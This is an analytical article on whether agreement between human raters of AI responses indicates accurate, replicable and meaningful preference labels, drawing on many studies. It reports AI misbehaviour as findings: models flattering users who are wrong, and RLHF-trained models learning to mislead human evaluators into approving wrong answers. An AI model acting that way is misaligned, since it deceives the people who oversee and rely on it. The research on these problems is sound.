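Both the accuracy formula and the Dawid–Skene model assume that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that raters share a bias, such as choosing the longer response 95% of the time. If the longer response is better in 70% of the pairs, they choose correctly 95% of the time on those pairs and wrongly 95% of the time on the other 30%.

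On every pair, 95% of raters favor one response and 5% favor the other, so kappa is $0.9^2$ = 0.81, or "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. The formula gives an accuracy of 95%, but the true accuracy of a single label is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

The majority label of three raters is right on about 70% of pairs. Adding raters won't help, because it makes the majority label more consistent on all pairs, including the roughly 30% where it is wrong.

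The votes are still independent in the sense that Kraemer's model requires, but the raters' mistakes are correlated. If one rater is wrong about a pair, a second rater is also wrong 85% of the time, compared with 32% if their mistakes were independent.

A Dawid–Skene model can't detect this. The votes have the same pattern as votes from raters who are right 95% of the time on every pair, so the model estimates that each rater is 95% accurate. When three raters all choose the wrong response, the model gives that response a probability above 99.9% of being the right one.

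*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes between errors that raters share on an item, stable differences between raters, and one rater's lapses. Differences and lapses lower kappa because they make raters disagree, but shared errors count as agreement. How much a developer should worry about shared errors depends on how often real raters make them, which several experiments have tested.

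### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers told AI models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or gave them no instruction about tone. The crowdworkers who judged the responses didn't see these instructions. One group marked each response for errors, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between responses. The researchers then checked a sample of responses themselves.

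| Tone | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Carelessness probably isn't the main explanation, because crowdworkers in an earlier experiment with a similar set-up passed more than 97% of attention checks.

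The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 responses per tone, so their ranking of the three tones is uncertain. They also knew the hypothesis and describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for sampling error to explain.

Hosking and colleagues also measured agreement. In the earlier experiment, Gwet's AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which they call good agreement. But AC1 tends to be higher than kappa when one label is much more common than the other, and most responses had no reported error. If individual crowdworkers flagged a fifth of the responses, an AC1 of 0.64 would correspond to a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.24. The study is therefore strong evidence that many people miss the same errors, but not that they do so while kappa is high.

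Crowdworkers also gave more assertive responses higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation is harder to interpret, because good responses may come across as more assertive.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human raters prefer it, using 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice.

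A single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6%. Agreeing with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though being truthful also helped. This dataset has only one rater per prompt, so kappa can't be calculated for comparison.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI judge grade both how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The judge matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 test items. The study covered the Anthropic data, Community Alignment, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses.

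| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Chosen response agreed less | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. In the Anthropic data, for example, the difference was +14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim. But in Chatbot Arena, the difference was largest for some of the claims that a good response should have challenged. The three datasets used different people, prompts and instructions, any of which could explain why their results differ.

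These average effects are too small to produce a high kappa. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena. If 59% of people preferred the more agreeable response in every pair, and nothing else affected their choices, kappa would be 0.03. To get the 0.81 in the example above, 95% of raters would have to make the same mistake. That could happen on particular kinds of pairs, and an average over the whole dataset would not show it.

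Other evidence suggests that people don't favor flattery in some settings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) created pairs in which an AI model rewrote a response to be more flattering while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority chose the flattering version only about half the time. AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The human result suggests that these raters had no general preference for flattery, though they could still have strongly preferred it in some pairs and disliked it in others.

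*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example responses used for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to imitate good answers. It found that the preference data was not consistently more sycophantic, so a model's flattery is weak evidence that raters rewarded flattery.

### Length and formatting

In Hosking and colleagues' study, quality ratings rose with length until the responses became repetitive. Longer responses often contain more useful information, so the rise alone doesn't show a bias.

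Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time. If 65.5% of raters preferred the response with the list in every such pair, and nothing else mattered, kappa would be only about 0.10.

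A slight preference in the labels can become much stronger in a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with controlled pairs in which one response was longer, more flattering, vaguer, more heavily formatted or had more jargon. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. So a bias in the labels can affect a model even when it is too weak to raise kappa noticeably.

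### Errors that raters can't easily check

Raters are most likely to share mistakes when the truth is hard to check and a wrong answer is convincing. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of responses, choosing between one that explained why the user was wrong and one that agreed with the user. The researchers used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 versions of the agreeing response, so it was probably more persuasive than a typical wrong answer.

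They usually preferred the truthful response, but did so less reliably for the harder misconceptions, which were those that the AI model Claude 2 considered most likely to be true. The published results cover the average person's choices and the majority's. An average can't reveal whether people made mistakes on the same pairs, but the drop on harder misconceptions suggests that they often did. (The researchers warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may actually be true.)

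Training on human judgements may make this problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which people approved wrong answers (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks, although the models had not improved at the tasks. A likely reason is that training penalises the mistakes raters notice, so a growing share of the remaining mistakes are ones most people miss.

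Experts also miss errors in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics the specialists had chosen. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. Four out of five test claims contained planted errors, so rejecting every one would apparently have scored about 80%. Many of the mistakes must therefore have come from accepting false claims.

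The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which they reviewed evidence from AI agents that disputed the existing labels. This suggests they could recognise the errors once the agents pointed them out. Huang and colleagues argue that agreement between annotators doesn't reveal "shared blind spots", but they didn't test this because they considered it impractical to find several experts for each topic.

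Agreement and accuracy can also go together. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured both for a trained in-house team that rated AI responses on several dimensions. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time. On 210 responses that a more experienced team had also rated, their accuracy averaged 91%. If the ratings had been two-way choices with independent mistakes, 81% unanimity would imply 93% accuracy, which is close to the measured 91%.

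This is some of the best evidence for trusting agreement, but it has two weaknesses. The ratings were heavily skewed towards certain values, which would raise both figures. And the experienced team worked from the same guidelines, so if the guidelines led both teams to the same mistake, that mistake would count as accurate.

### What a model learns from the mistakes

Random mistakes do little harm to a model that learns from many labels. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed this with simulations in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They created 3,000 items, each with a known true label from a set of five and a feature that helped to predict it. They then added errors to the labels to imitate human coders, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items, and tested it on the other 1,000. They repeated this for 200 levels of coder error, with kappas from 0 to 1, and varied how strongly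 the feature predicted the label.

When the errors were random, the network did well even at low kappas, because the errors contained no pattern to learn. It scored higher against the true labels than against the coders' labels, because some of its correct answers were marked wrong where the coders had made mistakes.

When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its test score was then too high, because the test labels contained the same error. This happened only when kappa was below about 0.55 if the feature was a very strong predictor of the true label, but with a weak predictor it could happen even when kappa was above 0.8, the usual threshold for good data.

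The same contrast applies to preference labels. Suppose raters choose correctly 70% of the time on every pair, with independent mistakes. Kappa is only 0.16, but a model with enough data can learn what makes a response better and become far more accurate than the raters. In the shared-bias example, single labels are almost as accurate, at 68%, but kappa is 0.81. A model trained on those labels would learn the bias and be right on only about 70% of pairs.

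A developer who tested models on new labels from the same raters would miss the problem and pick the worse model. A model that shared the raters' bias would match 95% of the labels, while one that always chose the better response would match only 68%.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterned errors by taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's labels predict the other's. They will if, for example, one coder tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions while the other labels them correctly. This test doesn't work directly on forced choices, because when two raters disagree about a pair, one has always chosen A and the other B. A developer could instead check whether one rater keeps choosing the longer or more flattering response in those pairs. Neither check can find a mistake that both raters make, because a shared mistake doesn't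 cause a disagreement.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, conclude that high agreement is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality set of labels. They studied word-sense labels, for which annotators choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. They compared the usual methods for evaluating trained annotators' labels with a probabilistic model of crowdworkers' labels. The model gave a measure of certainty for each final label, and the crowdworkers' labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels.

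Majority labels can be accurate even when agreement is low. If raters are independently right 70% of the time, kappa is 0.16, but the majority of fifteen raters is right 95% of the time. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because raters can share the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a problem for the alternative that Passonneau and Carpenter recommend too, if its model treats errors as independent. On a pair where 95% of raters have the same bias, collecting fifteen votes would only increase the probability that such a model assigns to the wrong answer.

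## Would a different group of raters choose the same responses?

Kappa predicts how often new raters would repeat the labels only if those raters come from the same pool as the original ones. If a developer recruits engineers in California, a high kappa is evidence that other engineers in California would choose the same responses. Teachers in Brazil might choose the same responses or the opposite ones, and the developer can't tell which from the engineers' votes, however many there are.

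### Two datasets with a high kappa

Suppose that in every pair, 90% of people prefer one response and 10% prefer the other. Kappa is then 0.64 if the labels A and B each get half of the votes across all pairs. Kappa depends on how large the minority is in each pair, but not on who belongs to it. If each person is in the minority on a different tenth of the pairs, everyone agrees with the majority on 90% of pairs. If the same tenth of people are in the minority on every pair, kappa is still 0.64, but the majority label from three randomly chosen raters matches those people's choice on only 2.8% of pairs.

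A developer who hires the same three people to label everything may never find out that this minority exists. There is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three belong to the majority, and kappa will then be 1.

Suppose that everyone agrees on 90% of the pairs, perhaps because one response contains an obvious mistake. The other 10% involve values, such as whether to comfort a grieving user in religious or secular terms, and people split evenly on them. Kappa is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, but the majority label for each pair that involves values depends entirely on which raters saw it.

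If the split follows religion, a developer who hires only religious raters will get a kappa of 1, and so will a developer who hires only secular ones. Their labels will be opposite on every pair that involves values. (Whether a majority should settle such a question at all is a separate problem.)

### Comparing two panels

To find out whether a second panel would choose the same responses, a developer can have it label the same pairs. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose a version of kappa for this, called cross-kappa. It compares each rater only with raters from the other panel. Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the preference shares of pair $i$ in the two populations. For forced choices with A and B assigned by coin toss, cross-kappa is

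$$\kappa_{\text{between}} = \text{average of } (2s_i-1)(2t_i-1)$$

This is the earlier formula for kappa with one of the two factors taken from the other population. In the religious example, it gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80. That would still pass the usual threshold for good replicability because most of the pairs are easy, even though cross-kappa is −1 on the pairs that involve values. It is therefore worth calculating cross-kappa separately for different kinds of prompt.

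Cross-kappa is also low when the raters within each panel disagree a lot. Wong and colleagues therefore divide cross-kappa by $\sqrt{\kappa_1\kappa_2}$, where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the two panels' own kappas. A result near 1 means that disagreement within the panels accounts for most of the disagreement between them.

Wong and colleagues compared raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, using four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. The videos, platform and questionnaire were the same in each city.

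| Emotion | Cities compared | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Cross-kappa after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, raters agreed reasonably well within each city, but a label from Mexico City did not help predict one from Kuala Lumpur. Raters in the two cities may have understood the word differently or read the faces differently. For awe, agreement was poor everywhere, and the two cities were more alike than their cross-kappa of 0.08 suggests.

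A developer who wants a high kappa has a reason to recruit similar people. If a panel draws equally from two groups, its kappa is

$$\kappa_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{\kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\kappa_{\text{between}}}{4}$$

The mixed panel has a kappa of 0.4, because kappa is 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between them. Dropping either group raises it to 0.6, even though no rater has changed their choice on any pair.

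Artstein and Poesio describe a similar problem with long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know the purpose of the research rather than because they follow the written instructions. Other people then can't reproduce the labels from those instructions. One condition Artstein and Poesio take from Krippendorff is that researchers should state how they chose their raters, so that others can recruit comparable ones.

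### Experts and crowdworkers

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest example of two panels that agree internally but not with each other. Sixteen AI systems summarised the same 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowdworkers scored all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts had all written about automatic summarisation. The crowdworkers each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia.

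The crowdworkers' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, and the experts' had 0.41. The experts then rechecked the scores on which they differed most, this time seeing each other's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. A developer choosing the panel with higher agreement would have picked the crowdworkers before the recheck and the experts after it.

Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to 0 between the experts' average scores and the crowdworkers' average scores. For one summary, which included the phrase "camera camera camera", the experts gave 5.0 for factual consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers' scores were of poor quality and used the experts' scores for the rest of the study.

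Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed the scores and added an AI judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5. The table gives correlations over all 1,600 summaries.

| Quality scored | Experts with crowdworkers | AI judge with experts | AI judge with crowdworkers | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.040 | 0.568 | 0.030 | 0.627 |
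| Consistency | 0.006 | 0.605 | 0.025 | 0.628 |
| Fluency | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.028 | 0.618 |
| Relevance | 0.072 | 0.594 | 0.073 | 0.613 |

The gap between the panels is larger than noise can explain. For coherence, the experts' average ratings had a reliability of 0.79, and the crowdworkers' had a reliability of 0.83. If both panels had measured the same thing, their averages should have correlated at about √(0.79 × 0.83) = 0.81, but they correlated at 0.04.

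The AI judge would seem fairly good if tested against the experts but useless if tested against the crowdworkers. From the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

Narayanan also looked at what each panel's scores depended on. The system that wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average scores, but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than expected by chance. The article being summarised explained 11% to 16% for the crowdworkers, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers' scores were therefore repeatable, but nobody could have used them to tell which system wrote better summaries.

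It is unclear what the crowdworkers were responding to. Fabbri and colleagues suggested that the crowdworkers let a general impression of each summary influence all four scores. But their overall scores correlated at only 0.068 with the experts', and summary length didn't explain their scores either. A data error could also be responsible. If somebody had attached the crowdworkers' scores to the wrong summaries of the same article, the crowdworkers would still appear to agree with each other, but their scores would have almost no connection with the systems or the experts. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduced published agreement figures, but that check can't detect such a mix-up. There is no direct evidence that one happened.

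How you combine the panels also matters. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports agreement of up to 0.247 between the experts and crowdworkers, for relevance, which is much higher than the correlation of 0.072. This may be because the calculation pooled all eight raters. They form 28 pairs, and in 13 of those both raters come from the same panel. Agreement within the panels would then raise the average to about 0.25, even if the panels hardly agreed with each other.

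*SummEval* is weaker evidence about preference labels than about ratings. In a forced choice between two summaries of one article, any effect of the article would cancel out, so you can't infer from the correlations how often the panels would choose the same summary. The panels also differed in both expertise and procedure, because only the experts had a second round. Nobody has shown that the experts were right. The AI judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that they were, since the judge may share some of their habits. Narayanan warns against reading the result as proof that crowdworkers do poor work.

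This is a single dataset, but Narayanan cites an earlier machine translation study in which professional translators and crowdworkers also ranked systems quite differently.

### Countries, politics and other differences

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models in late 2023 and rate the responses with a slider. They turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and ranked the models by their wins. The ranking depended on where people lived. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among people in Africa.

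Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced noisy rankings. People chose their own topics, so a regional difference could reflect what they asked about as well as what they liked. Only one person rated each set of responses, so nobody can calculate kappa within or between regions.

Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly sampled 100 Americans, picked the model those people rated highest, and checked how the wider population had rated it. When all 100 were white, the population as a whole rated the chosen model at least as highly as one chosen by a representative sample, but people who weren't white rated it lower. The overall average hid the loss to the minority, as kappa does in the first example above.

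Country may be a poor guide to values, however. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, such as a traditional or a secular outlook. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely, and many leaned towards each combination of values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites earlier research that also found much more variation in values within countries than between them. A panel from five countries could therefore leave out many points of view if it recruited similar people in each.

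Different groups may also appear to agree because the responses are too alike. When a model wrote four responses in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. The method used to make Community Alignment's responses more varied raised this to 60%. If both responses in a pair are secular, religious and secular raters may agree about which is better written. Their agreement on such pairs is little evidence of what they would choose if one response were religious.

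In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, one at a time, on five-point scales. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a model for ordered ratings, so they probably refer to the odds of giving a higher rating. On that reading, if 50% of women rated a response at or above some level of toxicity, about 45% of men would.

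Ali and colleagues tested whether gender, age, politics and ethnicity affected ratings on five scales, and found significant effects in only 7 of the 20 combinations. For helpfulness, probably the scale closest to an ordinary preference label, only age had a significant effect, with people in their fifties giving lower ratings. People within each group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group tested.

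Two groups can rate responses differently and still choose the same ones. If men find every response slightly less toxic than women do, both groups can still pick the same response as the less toxic one in every pair. Similarly, Narayanan reports that demographic groups in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, differed more in how readily they called a conversation unsafe than in which conversations they flagged. But such differences can still affect a trained model. Models that Ali and colleagues trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than those they trained on men's.

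In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), raters made about 23,000 judgments about which of two actions was preferable in a given situation. One action showed a particular trait and the other didn't, and every demographic group chose the action with the trait about equally often. This is encouraging, but most of the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Similar averages also don't prove that the groups made the same choices, since two groups could each choose the action with the trait half the time and still disagree about every situation.

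### Reporting agreement within and between groups

A developer who suspects that groups differ can report agreement both within and between groups. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often the shuffled data give an equally extreme result.

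They applied this to safety labels that 104 Americans gave to the same 350 chatbot conversations in DICES. They measured agreement within groups with Krippendorff's alpha and agreement between groups with a version of cross-kappa.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
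| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age alone had a significant effect, but some combinations of race and gender did. In a second dataset, 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media posts were. In six of the regions, raters agreed significantly more with each other than with raters from other regions, though agreement was low everywhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, for example, agreement was 0.142 among raters in the region and 0.104 between them and everyone else.

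The ratio can be misleading on its own. Suppose two groups favor the same response in every pair, but 95% of the first group choose it and only 75% of the second. Kappa is 0.81 within the first group, 0.25 within the second and 0.45 between them. Dividing each within-group kappa by 0.45 gives ratios of 1.8 and 0.56, so the first group seems to have its own point of view even though the two majorities never differ. Dividing cross-kappa by $\sqrt{\kappa_1\kappa_2}$ gives exactly 1, which correctly suggests that the groups rank the responses alike. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that a ratio below 1, as for Asian women, means the group contains subgroups that agree more with outsiders, but less consistent labelling within the group could produce the same ratio.

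Comparing groups is expensive because each pair needs votes from every group. The study of offensive posts collected about 24 ratings per post, at least three from each region, whereas HelpSteer3 has three to five raters per pair. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest first having a very diverse panel label a small set of items in full, then recruiting raters for the main dataset based on the differences that appear. Few existing datasets allow the comparison. Narayanan checked 13 that researchers use to test AI judges, and only *SummEval* had everything needed to repeat the analysis on individual items.

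Even with many raters, the groups can be very small. Dividing the 104 raters by five racial categories, two genders and three age groups gives 30 groups, with an average of about 3.5 people each. Nine white men form 36 pairs of raters, and one man with unusual ratings would be in eight of them.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If you run 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level on groups that don't really differ, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. In the table, only the ratio for white men remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues limited the combinations they explored because of this risk, but a developer who tests fewer groups is also more likely to miss a real difference.

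Someone also has to choose which groups to compare, and the usual demographic categories may not separate the people who disagree. In the first example, a tenth of people disagreed with everyone else on every pair. If that tenth is spread evenly among men and women, kappa is 0.64 among men, among women and between the two groups. The developer would find no difference between men and women, even though the same tenth of people would still lose every vote.

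## Do agreed preferences express the values the labels are meant to carry?

Suppose a developer wants an honest model, and all five raters choose Response A over Response B. To treat that label as evidence about honesty, the developer has to accept several claims that the votes alone don't establish, and kappa supports some of those claims much better than others.

| Claim | What a high kappa tells the developer |
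|---|---|
| The raters have a preference between the responses | They aren't mostly guessing, but they may share a shortcut |
| The task records that preference fully | Very little, because a forced choice has a winner even if raters like both responses |
| The preference concerns the intended concept | The raters probably read the instructions alike, but perhaps not as the developer meant them |
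| The developer should want to satisfy the preference | Nothing |

### Do the raters have a preference?

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this happens in preference data too. They start from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found only a weak relationship between people's answers to the same political question at different times. Many people apparently had no settled view, but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

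Other answers reflect a preference that the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Such a preference is real when the person states it, but it may change if the question is worded differently.

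Kappa is some protection against non-attitudes, because people who guess independently don't agree beyond chance. In fact, it limits how often raters can contradict themselves. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular rater would choose A if they saw a pair afresh. When A and B are equally common, the kappa between a rater's first and second answers is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all raters and pairs. The kappa between different raters comes from averaging $2p-1$ over the raters of each pair before squaring it. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

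$$\kappa_{\text{same rater}} \;\ge\; \kappa_{\text{different raters}}$$

If kappa between independent raters is 0.60, those raters would repeat at least 80% of their own choices under the same conditions. Raters with no opinions could reach 0.60 only if something else led them toward the same choices. For instance, raters who don't care which of two greetings is better might all pick the one with an exclamation mark, and they would pick it again a week later.

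Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100 rather than choosing between responses. One was PRISM, a set of conversations that Kirk and colleagues collected from people in 75 countries. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had scored similar material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those cases (20%).

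Some of those people had good reason to change their score, because the two responses differed in more than half of the 136 cases. Only 44 cases had exactly the same prompt, response and model. In one of these, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.

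The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences built on the spot. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real view that was still forming. They judged the cases mainly by their content. If they couldn't think of a preference anyone might hold about a greeting, they called the changing scores a non-attitude. That is reasonable, but it can't show what the person was thinking, and a greeting might score lower because a warmer one was on the screen beside it. The researchers also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% is not an estimate of how many labels lack a preference behind them.

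The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI model are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

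The averages for these pairs show two kinds of instability. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49. People had moved in both directions. For the reactor requests, the average fell from 80 to 65. Movement in both directions lowers agreement between raters, so kappa would reflect it. A shift that most people share would not lower agreement if everyone saw the same wording. (One researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and a careful reader might disagree about the reactor pair, since maximising power output sounds more like a legitimate aim than ignoring alarms.)

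### Does it matter which raters the developer keeps?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. They split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew panels of five, and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

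The published 18.6% seems to combine two separate counts. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Those 28 changes would be about 18.6% of a dataset of 150 requests. If so, removing the inconsistent raters would have changed about 11% of verdicts.

The measure of inconsistency also penalises people for distinguishing between requests on the same theme. In PluriHarms, one request asks how a school records and shares grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. The first had an average rating of 28 and the second 51. Somebody who sees a large difference between them will have more varied ratings within the privacy theme, and so look less consistent, than somebody who rates both at 50. The experiment therefore shows that verdicts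 depend on which raters the developer keeps, but not that the remaining raters had more genuine opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain why people contradict themselves, because the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and subject of the request. They accept that for many preferences built on the spot, the instability doesn't matter much if it averages out. Somebody who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model can learn it from enough votes. Averaging doesn't help, in their view, where there is no preference to find or where the choice follows the order or wording of the question.

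They also concede that their evidence applies to some judgements more than others. Comparing two actual responses is often easier than stating a view on an abstract question, and people probably do have stable preferences where one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with contested judgements, such as those about political neutrality, harm and emotional support. The small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some direct evidence about choices between responses. Its 68% repeat rate corresponds to a same-rater kappa of about 0.36. If that figure held for a whole dataset of forced choices, kappa between independent raters could not exceed it.

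### What a forced choice leaves out

A rater may have a clear opinion, such as that both responses are fine, but no button for it. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this is, using questions about life in Malaysia. In an example from the paper, a user asks when the country became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak on Borneo, was formed in 1963. Someone who knows this history might accept either answer.

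Twenty Malaysians took part, and for each of 107 prompts, three of them read three AI-written responses and marked each one as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses. On those prompts, a developer who kept only the most popular response would have discarded another that most of the raters also accepted. On 44 prompts, at least two responses tied for most popular.

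Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence that several cultural or practical points of view can each support a valid answer. The 79% is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If every participant had accepted each response at random with a probability of 65%, you would still expect about 80% of prompts to have two or more majority-accepted responses. The instructions may have led participants to accept more responses, since they said that there was no single correct answer and that people might disagree.

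The participants' written reasons are more informative than the percentage. One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three people accepted a response with pragmatic office advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business habits. The responses were useful in different ways. But the sample is small, the researchers chose contentious topics, and three people per prompt give only a rough idea of what a majority would accept. The study shows that people can accept several answers to such questions, but not how often Malaysians do.

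A developer could object that preference labels were never meant to record what is acceptable. You can be happy with two restaurants and still prefer one, and a forced choice is a sensible way to find out which. That is a good reply when raters do prefer one response. Chua and colleagues didn't ask their participants to choose, so the study can't show how many had a favourite or whether a forced choice would have made them appear to agree. The problem arises when somebody infers more than a preference from the label, for example that the losing response was wrong.

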